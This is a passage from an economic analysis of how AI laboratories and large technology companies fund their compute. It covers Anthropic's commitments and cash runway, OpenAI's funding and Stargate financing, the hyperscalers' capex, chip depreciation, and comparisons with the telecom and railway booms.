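Some of the $900 billion may never fall due. Of the $895.4 billion in the earlier amendment, $213.8 billion came from agreements that could still be cancelled or that depended on conditions such as regulatory approval or the supplier's ability to raise money. Either side can cancel one SpaceX contract, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The remaining $680 billion or so of the total, about three-quarters, came from agreements without such cancellation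 rights or conditions. It includes at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity (Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

The conditions also matter for Epoch AI's conclusion, because a signed commitment from Anthropic does not prove that anyone has financed the machines. Some suppliers have yet to borrow the money for the chips and buildings they have promised to Anthropic, and Anthropic warned investors that this capacity could arrive late or not at all if financing becomes unavailable.

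### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June. That is 15% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for the twelve months from October 2026, and about 1% of its total commitments. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

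The commitments are less alarming than the headline number because they are spread over many years. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to come due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first twelve months, the bill averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter rate. Growth of about 50% a year would get it there by the middle of that period. That is much slower than Anthropic has been growing, but the company will surely sign more contracts in the meantime, which would add to the bill.

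Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic had to rent half its compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, which supports his claim, because a company that had ordered too much would not have needed to rent more. But Anthropic made many of its largest commitments after he said this, when its forecasts must have been far higher, so even their 10th percentile may no longer be very cautious.

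The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could meet its commitments without borrowing or raising more money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its November share listing raised another $81.3 billion by the lower published count, from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If it still has all of this, its revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and its costs other than compute stay at about $16 billion, the money would last roughly four years. If revenue halved, it would last less than three years.

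In the first case, the lenders in the June deal would probably get most of their money back before the cash ran out. In the second, about half the debt on a five-year lease that began this autumn would still be outstanding, and Broadcom would have to decide whether to take over the lease or sell the racks. Anthropic could make its cash last longer by cancelling whatever contracts it can and spending less on staff, but it would also have to stop adding compute, and its training budget would stop growing long before it missed a payment.

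## OpenAI: spending ahead of revenue

OpenAI is the test of how far investors can fund a lab whose revenue does not cover its compute. It expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and has committed to about $50 billion of compute that year. Investors cover that shortfall, along with staff, marketing and all other expenses.

### Investors' money from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft made the first large investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, and followed it in January 2023 with a second that press reports put at about $10 billion. In return it got a stake in the company and a share of its revenue. *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) gives that share as a fifth, which would be about $7 billion in 2026.

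| Date | Amount | Valuation, including the new money | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | – | Microsoft |
| January 2023 | about $10 billion (press reports) | about $29 billion (press reports) | Microsoft |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| February to March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
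| November 2026, still open | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion (press reports) | $1.25 trillion | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's funding round of early 2026 was larger than all its earlier ones combined. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of it, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank. Amazon said it would pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions.

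This way of paying for compute depends on a rising valuation. Investors put in $122 billion for about 14% of OpenAI. At the previous year's valuation of $300 billion, they would have received about 41%, and OpenAI could not have sold stakes that large many times.

The latest round has gone much worse. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to $20 billion because some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). OpenAI received about $11 billion on 6 November. CNBC reported a total of $15 billion a few days later, but on 1 December the Financial Times still reported a total of about $11 billion, and OpenAI had given investors more time to decide. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy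 clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

OpenAI could probably still raise more money by lowering its valuation, which is almost 50% higher than in March. If it sold $30 billion of shares at the March valuation, the existing owners would give up about 3.5% of the company, compared with 2.4% at the current valuation. That difference is small, though a lower valuation would embarrass a company about to list its shares.

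### Revenue, losses and compute by year

The figures below come mostly from documents that OpenAI showed investors and journalists then reported, because the company does not publish accounts.

| Year | Revenue | Cash burned | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion (press reports) | – | $6.8 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| 2025 | $13 billion (press reports) | about $8 billion (press reports) | roughly $18 billion (derived from Epoch AI's figures) |
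| 2026 | $35 billion (company projection) | $45 billion (press report of a projection) | about $50 billion (committed, according to Epoch AI) |
| 2027 | $105 billion (company projection) | $40 billion (press report of a projection) | – |

The projections for 2026 and 2027 come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. The 2025 compute figure is twice Epoch AI's $9 billion projection for R&D compute, because OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference that year.

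Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, which fits the table fairly well. Revenue has grown at a similar rate, from a run rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. OpenAI is therefore no closer to paying for its compute from revenue than it was a year ago. It spent about $1.40 on compute per dollar of revenue in 2025 and will spend about the same per dollar in 2026, while Anthropic's figure has fallen by more than three-quarters since early 2025.

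OpenAI's total costs were much higher than its compute costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its loss was about $21 billion, far more than the cash it burned, partly because pay in shares adds to the loss without using cash.

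The most recent quarters look somewhat better. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third, with adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion. Costs per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to $2.09. These losses exclude share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the third-quarter loss to the $13.5 billion that the Financial Times reported.

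Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, 70% more than OpenAI's, but part of that gap comes from accounting differences. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

Definitions may also explain part of a revision in October. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure was net, so the higher one may have included partners' shares. The lower figure is at least consistent with the quarterly revenue. If it is right, OpenAI will reach its $35 billion for 2026 even if revenue doesn't grow after September.

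The amount investors would have to put in before OpenAI broke even depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. The table assumes that costs, excluding stock-based pay, keep rising by 24% a quarter, as they did between the second and third quarters.

| Revenue growth | Time until revenue covers costs | Losses until then |
|---|---|---|
| 49% a quarter, as in the third quarter | 1 year | $27 billion |
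| 32% a quarter, or threefold a year | just over 3 years | about $240 billion |

In the first case, the money from the last big funding round would be more than enough. The second case assumes growth that almost no company of this size has achieved, yet it would cost nearly nine times as much as the first. OpenAI's revenue would also have to pass $1 trillion a year before the company broke even, which isn't believable. If revenue only triples each year, OpenAI will have to slow the growth of its costs.

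OpenAI seems to plan on this. Its projections imply cash spending (revenue plus cash burned) of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, only 1.8 times as much.

### Commitments and Stargate

OpenAI's longer-term plans also imply slower growth. It forecasts compute spending of about $750 billion through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year, according to Parekh. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and annual spending starts at $50 billion, spending would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year and reach roughly $300 billion in 2030. If it kept tripling every year instead, the five years would cost $6 trillion. So even the most ambitious plan OpenAI has shown investors would cut the growth rate of its compute budget by far more than half.

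It is unclear how much of the $750 billion OpenAI could still cancel. Parekh treats the figures as forecasts, but Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a report that OpenAI has more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments. The $750 billion is about 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, while the commitments that Anthropic must pay before the end of 2030 are less than seven times its own.

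Much of this computing belongs to a programme called Stargate. OpenAI, SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, announced it at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years, beginning with $100 billion immediately, and to build 10 gigawatts of data centres. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already running some of OpenAI's work by September 2025. That month the partners named five more sites, which brought the total planned so far to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion.

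Under Stargate, other companies borrow and build, and OpenAI pays them rent. This is why OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and quarterly capital expenditure of only $46 million, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. Oracle has a contract with OpenAI that press reports value at $300 billion over about five years, but it must pay for the buildings and chips long before it collects most of the rent. In November, Oracle said it had all the money it needed for its current round of investment, some of it from suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle's lenders still depend on OpenAI paying its rent.

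OpenAI's spending totals have changed several times. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The newer totals stop at 2030, so they are not necessarily a cut. Nvidia more clearly reduced its planned investment in OpenAI. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of its chips, but it instead invested $30 billion in the early 2026 funding round.

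OpenAI's largest single project is a 10-gigawatt campus that it leased in August 2026 from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Reports in July described a project of the same size by the same developer in southern Ohio that would cost more than $500 billion, including chips. This campus alone would match all of Stargate as first announced. Its first phase should open by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026).

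### How Nvidia's guarantee would work

The Ohio project is also the largest example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer, or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. In July Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion. As Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) describe it in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, the problem was that OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. The deal under discussion would work like this:

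1. OpenAI signs a long lease on the campus, and SB Energy uses the promised rent to support its borrowing.
2. Nvidia promises to cover up to about $250 billion if OpenAI fails to pay, so lenders charge SB Energy a lower rate.
3. SB Energy builds the data centres, and OpenAI fills them with Nvidia's chips. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reports that Nvidia was also considering $350 billion of financing for the chips.
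4. Nvidia records the chip sales as revenue when it delivers them.
5. OpenAI pays for the campus and the chips over many years, out of its revenue and whatever it has raised from investors, including Nvidia.

The guarantee would be more than eight times as large as the one Broadcom gave Anthropic's lenders in June. It would come from the private sector, though OpenAI's finance chief had briefly suggested that the federal government might provide one.

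In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it installs 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price passes set targets. At the last target, $600, all the shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell them to pay for chips, so the arrangement is in effect a discount that grows if the deal raises AMD's share price.

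### Vendor credit or overstated demand

Makers of aircraft and farm machinery routinely lend to their customers, because they know what the equipment is worth second-hand and can find another user if the buyer fails. A chip company is well placed to do the same.

The case is strongest when chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia invests $30 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $8 billion to make. If another customer would have paid $30 billion in cash for the same chips, Nvidia has given up that cash, so its stake in OpenAI has cost it $30 billion rather than $8 billion. The investment hasn't created any demand, since Nvidia would have sold the chips anyway.

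If no other customer wants the chips, the same transaction gives Nvidia $30 billion of revenue that exists only because it supplied the money, and makes both companies look healthier than they are. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent billions of dollars to new telephone companies in the late 1990s to buy their equipment. When those customers went bankrupt, the suppliers lost both the loans and the sales.

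The shortage of computing in 2026 supports the first interpretation. OpenAI's revenue also comes mostly from outside the circle, since businesses now provide more than half of it and ChatGPT subscribers much of the rest. The number of these customers grows every quarter.

But customers will provide only $35 billion of the roughly $80 billion OpenAI will spend in 2026, less than half. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to OpenAI, supplied two-thirds of the $122 billion round. Including SoftBank, whose subsidiary is now OpenAI's landlord, the share is 90%. Demand for OpenAI's products is therefore much better established than OpenAI's own demand for chips at the planned scale, which depends on suppliers continuing to pay for part of it. OpenAI's difficulty in raising even $20 billion this autumn suggests that investors with nothing to sell it are more cautious, at least at the price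 it is asking.

Nvidia's guarantee would also carry the same risk as Broadcom's, that the customer defaults in a slump that hurts the guarantor's own sales.

### What the banks expected

Two banks estimated how much outside money OpenAI would need. In November 2025, HSBC's analysts projected a shortfall of $207 billion by 2030. They expected OpenAI to pay $792 billion for rented computing between late 2025 and 2030, and subtracted the revenue, cash and credit they thought it would have. In December, Deutsche Bank estimated that OpenAI would burn $143 billion from 2024 to 2029 before it brought in more cash than it used.

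HSBC's compute figure was close to OpenAI's current forecast of $750 billion. Since February 2026, investors have committed about $133 billion, nearly two-thirds of the additional funding HSBC thought OpenAI would need by 2030.

OpenAI's revenue has been higher than the company expected. It reached $13 billion in 2025, against an internal target of $10 billion. Press reports in March 2025 put OpenAI's projection for 2026 at $29.4 billion, and the company now expects $35 billion.

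The extra revenue has not reduced the need for outside money, because spending grew even more. In September 2025 the press reported that OpenAI expected to burn $17 billion in 2026, and the latest projection is $45 billion. Together with the $40 billion projected for 2027, that is already 60% of Deutsche Bank's six-year total. The funding gap is partly a choice, because when sales go well OpenAI can persuade investors to pay for a larger compute budget. Good news about revenue may therefore widen the gap.

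### The planned listing and how long the cash would last

A share listing would give OpenAI access to far more investors. OpenAI confidentially submitted draft listing documents in June 2026, but in September Altman moved the plan to 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The Financial Times now reports that OpenAI is aiming for the first half of 2027. Anthropic's listing shows that public investors will invest very large sums in an AI laboratory, but Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first half of 2026. OpenAI will have to raise money while losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

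OpenAI has not published its cash balance, so we can only roughly estimate how long its money will last. The $133 billion that investors have committed in 2026 would cover the projected cash burn for 2026 and 2027 and leave $48 billion, enough for about another year at the same rate. This estimate excludes any cash OpenAI held at the start of 2026.

The estimate assumes that Amazon's $35 billion arrives and that revenue more than doubles in 2027. Without Amazon's money, OpenAI would have only $13 billion left at the end of 2027. If revenue also only doubled that year, to $70 billion, while OpenAI spent as much as planned, it would burn $75 billion during the year and run out of money around September.

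In practice OpenAI would raise more money or cut its spending before then. It has no large loans of its own to repay, so it could borrow, though lenders would probably want a guarantor or a high interest rate. As at Anthropic, R&D compute is the easiest large cost to cut without losing revenue immediately. A listing in the first half of 2027 would come only a few months before the money ran out in the bad case, so a further delay could force OpenAI to raise money another way or cut spending.

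## Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: paying from the profits of other businesses

OpenAI needs investors to cover losses of more than $10 billion a quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could cover losses of that size from its own profits. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Most of that profit comes from advertising.

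A company with profits like these can train a model without first convincing a lender or a new investor that the model will make money. The spending may also bring in money indirectly. The chips that run chatbots can also run the software that selects which posts and advertisements people see, and better AI helps to sell office software and cloud services. Google also has existing profits to protect, because a chatbot's answer can replace a search and the advertisements beside it. Training models at a loss could make sense for Google if it protects those profits.

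Meta is the clearest case, because it has no large cloud business and must earn back the cost of its models mostly through its own products. Its new AI product, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta told investors in October that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta can pay for that year from its advertising profits, while a start-up with the same plan would need outside funding. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also controls most of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him.

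### Capital expenditure and the cash to pay for it

Capital expenditure (capex) by the four companies will have roughly tripled in two years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (company forecast) | 2027 (company guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion | about $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | to "increase significantly" |
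| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | about $170 billion | – |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | – |
| Total | about $245 billion | about $410 billion | $720–740 billion | – |

Fitzgerald collected the forecasts for 2026. Amazon's 2025 figure comes from *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), and the other past figures come from the companies' earlier results. The definitions differ slightly, as Microsoft's figures are for calendar years and include equipment on long leases, while Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites.

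Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Gerut puts Alphabet alone at $300 billion, though it isn't clear that the figure comes from Alphabet.

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent more than $210 billion on capex. Their combined operating profit was about $128 billion, according to company results for Microsoft (*FY27 Q1*), Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026), and Gerut's figure for Alphabet. A legal settlement reduced Meta's profit by about $10 billion, but even without it, capex would have been far above the combined profit.

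A company can spend more than its profit for a long time, because depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on old equipment, reduces profit but uses no cash. Operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it buys equipment, is a better measure of what the company can afford. Free cash flow is what remains after those purchases.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Equipment spending as a share of operating cash flow |
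|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | −$42.4 billion | 125% |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | −$9.1 billion | 121% |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | about $33 billion | −$2.1 billion | about 106% |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | – | positive | below 100% |

Alphabet's operating cash flow is from Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026). Meta's operating cash flow is its free cash flow, from Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), with capex added back.

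Three of the four companies now spend more cash on equipment than their operations generate. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive in the financial year ending in June 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Together the four had $62 billion of free cash flow in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Adding capex back to that $62 billion suggests that their operations bring in around $650 billion to $700 billion a year. If this grew by 29% in 2027, as Amazon's did over the past year, and capex reached $1 trillion, the companies would have to find another $100 billion to $160 billion. At 20% growth, they would need $160 billion to $220 billion. Neither estimate includes dividends or share buybacks, on which Microsoft alone spent $10.2 billion last quarter.

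Alphabet has already started raising money from outside investors. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The stock may be part of the June total. For comparison, the large technology companies together borrowed an average of $32 billion a year through safe corporate bonds from 2015 to 2024, according to Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*.

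These companies could raise much more. Alphabet is worth about $3.4 trillion, so it could sell $100 billion of new shares and its existing owners would give up only about 3% of the company. But once a company spends more than its cash flow, it needs outsiders to agree to its plans, which has always been OpenAI's position.

Alphabet's spending is also harder to cut than its capex figures suggest. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. These stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together they equal more than six years of operating cash flow at the current rate, though some of the purchases are for equipment that Alphabet will sell or rent out.

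Capex figures can also leave out part of what a company is building. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners pay for the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings, with leases starting in 2028 and 2029.

### How much of the capex pays for training

Most of these machines do not train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes inference as well as training, so training alone used an even smaller share.

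Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. The rest supports search, advertising, other products and Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including serving Gemini, uses slightly less than half of the total. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, before it turned more strongly towards frontier AI. Epoch AI describes all these figures as tentative.

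A training budget is much smaller than capex, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of Alphabet's $200 billion for 2026 buys machines for DeepMind and half of those machines are used for R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025. That gives $50 billion of research equipment, which costs $10 billion a year if it lasts five years. If final training runs use a tenth of it, they account for about $1 billion a year, excluding electricity. The calculation assumes OpenAI's proportions and ignores machines from earlier years, but it shows that Alphabet could reassign machines from other uses and multiply its training budget without increasing its capex.

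Training would probably have to take a larger share of the four companies' capex, because capex is growing more slowly than training costs. Their capex grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026, and would grow by only about 1.4 if it reached $1 trillion in 2027. Training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year.

Other users can give up only so much compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the total.

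### How long the chips stay useful

If a company buys $700 billion of equipment, roughly what the four will spend in 2026, it pays the suppliers at once but deducts the cost from its profits in equal parts over the years it expects to use the equipment. The annual charge is $140 billion over five years, or $175 billion over four.

Depreciation charges also build up. If the company bought the same amount every year and wrote it off over five years, depreciation would rise by $140 billion a year until it reached $700 billion in the fifth year. Profits therefore look better early in an investment boom than they will later, even if spending stops growing.

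The actual depreciation charges are lower, because buildings last longer than chips. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, which it generally writes off over six years. The rest went to data centres, which it writes off over seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $200 billion of spending split this way adds about $25 billion a year in depreciation, or $47 billion if the servers last only three years.

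Other companies are also spending more on short-lived equipment. Assets such as chips made up half of Microsoft's capex a year ago and now make up about 75%, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

Critics think the companies overestimate how long their equipment will last. Storm, an economist who regards the AI boom as a bubble, estimates that servers and networking equipment last three to five years. He warns that AI chips could be obsolete in two or three, because Nvidia releases a new generation every year and its Blackwell chips need new servers and sometimes new data centres. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry similarly accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. Earlier that year, Amazon had cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster.

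Market prices in 2026 support the companies' view that older AI chips stay useful after a new generation arrives. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. Older chips kept their value well, but this happened during a shortage, which may not last.

The two sides are partly discussing different questions, namely how long a chip stays in use and how quickly it loses value. Suppose a new chip rents for $2.30 an hour and the price falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, in line with the improvement in price-performance. In its sixth year the chip still earns about 43 cents an hour, several times the cost of its electricity, so its owner has good reason to keep it running. But it earns 73% of its six years' rent in the first three years, when its owner has recorded only half of its cost as an expense. Six years may therefore be a fair estimate of how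 long people will use the chip, but spreading its cost evenly over those years understates how quickly it loses value.

Slower hardware progress would reduce this problem. If price-performance improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the chip would earn 63% of its rent in its first three years, and companies could keep it longer.

### How much revenue the investment needs

Sceptics often ask how much customers would have to pay for all this equipment to be worth buying. The calculation is:

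required yearly revenue = (yearly capital cost + running costs) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The table applies it to the $700 billion of equipment and assumes running costs of $60 billion a year.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly capital cost | Revenue needed for a 25% margin | Revenue needed for a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $117 billion | $236 billion | $353 billion |
| 5 years | $140 billion | $267 billion | $400 billion |
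| 4 years | $175 billion | $313 billion | $470 billion |
| 3 years | $233 billion | $391 billion | $587 billion |

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published the best-known version, *AI's $600B Question*, in June 2024. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year, doubled this to cover the rest of the data centre and its energy, and doubled it again so that the companies selling AI services could earn a 50% margin. This put the revenue needed each year at $600 billion, and he estimated that actual AI revenue was about $500 billion short.

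The margin accounts for half of Cahn's total, and the result also depends on how long the industry has to collect the revenue. The $600 billion is the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's chips, or $120 billion a year if they last five years. The industry needs $600 billion every year only after it has bought chips at that rate for five years. Comparing the full $600 billion with revenue for 2024 alone therefore made the gap look larger than it was at the time.

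In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, even after counting money that customers saved by using AI. Bain expected capex of $500 billion a year and assumed that companies can sustain capex of about a quarter of their revenue, rather than estimating how long chips last. The four companies alone have already passed that level of capex, and in the third quarter their capex was 43% of their total revenue, which includes Amazon's grocery sales. By Bain's ratio, their capex for 2026 would need about $2.9 trillion of revenue. But fast-growing businesses normally invest a larger share of their revenue than mature ones, so the ratio may be too strict for now.

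Storm's argument is more pessimistic because it concerns running costs. He believes inference costs rise faster than AI companies' revenue, citing Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the industry, who analyzed OpenAI's quarterly figures. If serving customers costs more than they pay, each new customer adds to the loss, and no amount of revenue can repay the investment. Storm also expects cheap Chinese models to force prices down.

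Anthropic's margin of more than 80% after inference costs is strong evidence against this argument, at least for 2026.

Cloud revenue is a more direct test. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had revenue of $46.0 billion, up 39% from a year earlier. Microsoft's Azure had $33.2 billion, up 48%, and Google Cloud had $30.7 billion, up 103%. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $157 billion annualized.

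Cahn's 50% margin can serve as the standard, which means revenue must be twice capex. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft spent about $337 billion on capex in 2025. Doubling that and spreading it over five years gives a target of $135 billion of extra revenue a year, which their cloud businesses passed. The companies plan to spend $590 billion in 2026, which raises the target to $236 billion. If all three cloud businesses keep their present growth rates, they will add about $264 billion over the next year. If Google Cloud's growth slows to 50% and the other two keep theirs, they will add only about $199 billion and miss the target.

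This test favors the companies in some ways, because it leaves out electricity costs and counts cloud revenue unrelated to AI. It also counts Google Cloud's sales of complete TPU systems, which may bring in money only once. It works against the companies in other ways, because it includes Amazon's warehouses in the costs of the cloud businesses and leaves out the benefits of AI that improves search or advertising. It can't be applied to Meta in the same way, because improvements to Meta's advertising are hard to separate from its other growth.

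Signed contracts suggest that demand will continue for a while. Microsoft's business customers have committed to spend $677 billion, up 73% from a year ago. AWS customers have committed to spend $578 billion, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply.

But some of the orders come from AI labs that the cloud companies help finance, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so those orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from businesses with established profits.

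### Shareholders and lenders in the autumn of 2026

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, the day after it published its third-quarter results. The company lost about $500 billion of market value on the worst trading day in its history, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after it published its results that evening. Meta's shares rose at first but were about 10% lower by 30 October, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, ended 29 October down just 0.2%.

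It's hard to tell how much of this was a reaction to AI spending, because the older businesses also disappointed investors. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. Sales at Amazon's own online stores grew by only 2%, partly because Prime Day fell in an earlier quarter than it had the year before. One analyst, Luke Lango, thought investors were punishing Alphabet because it was now paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

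Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can fund unprofitable AI models only while their older businesses earn enough, and AI may be weakening Google's search business. If people ask chatbots instead of searching, Google will have a stronger reason to invest in AI but less money to spend.

Amazon and Alphabet kept their 2026 forecasts, and Meta raised the lower end of its range. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

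Lenders have been more willing to finance the strongest companies than the AI laboratories. Alphabet sold its $28.7 billion of notes shortly before banks hesitated over the October loan for Anthropic's chips. But even these companies may eventually reach a limit. Storm cites a JPMorgan Chase forecast that their cash flow and the market for safe corporate bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion that data centres needed in 2026, but not the more than $1.4 trillion expected to be needed in 2030. Analysts now expect technology companies' infrastructure spending to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut, so the industry could approach that limit two or three years early.

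### Comparison with railways and telecoms

The four companies' capex for 2026 is about 2.3% of US GDP, and $1 trillion in 2027 would be about 3%. Epoch AI estimated in May that all AI capex would approach 3% of US GDP during 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the spending's share of the US economy because some of the data centres are abroad.

American telecoms companies invested just over 1% of GDP in 2000, at the peak of their boom, and British railway investment reached about 7% of GDP in 1847. Relative to the economy, AI investment is already about twice as large as the telecoms boom but less than half as large as the railway boom. Investment on the British scale would be about $2.2 trillion a year in the United States today, so the economy can support more than it does now. But both booms ended badly for investors. Telecoms investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and British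 railway investment fell by more than half in the three years after its peak.

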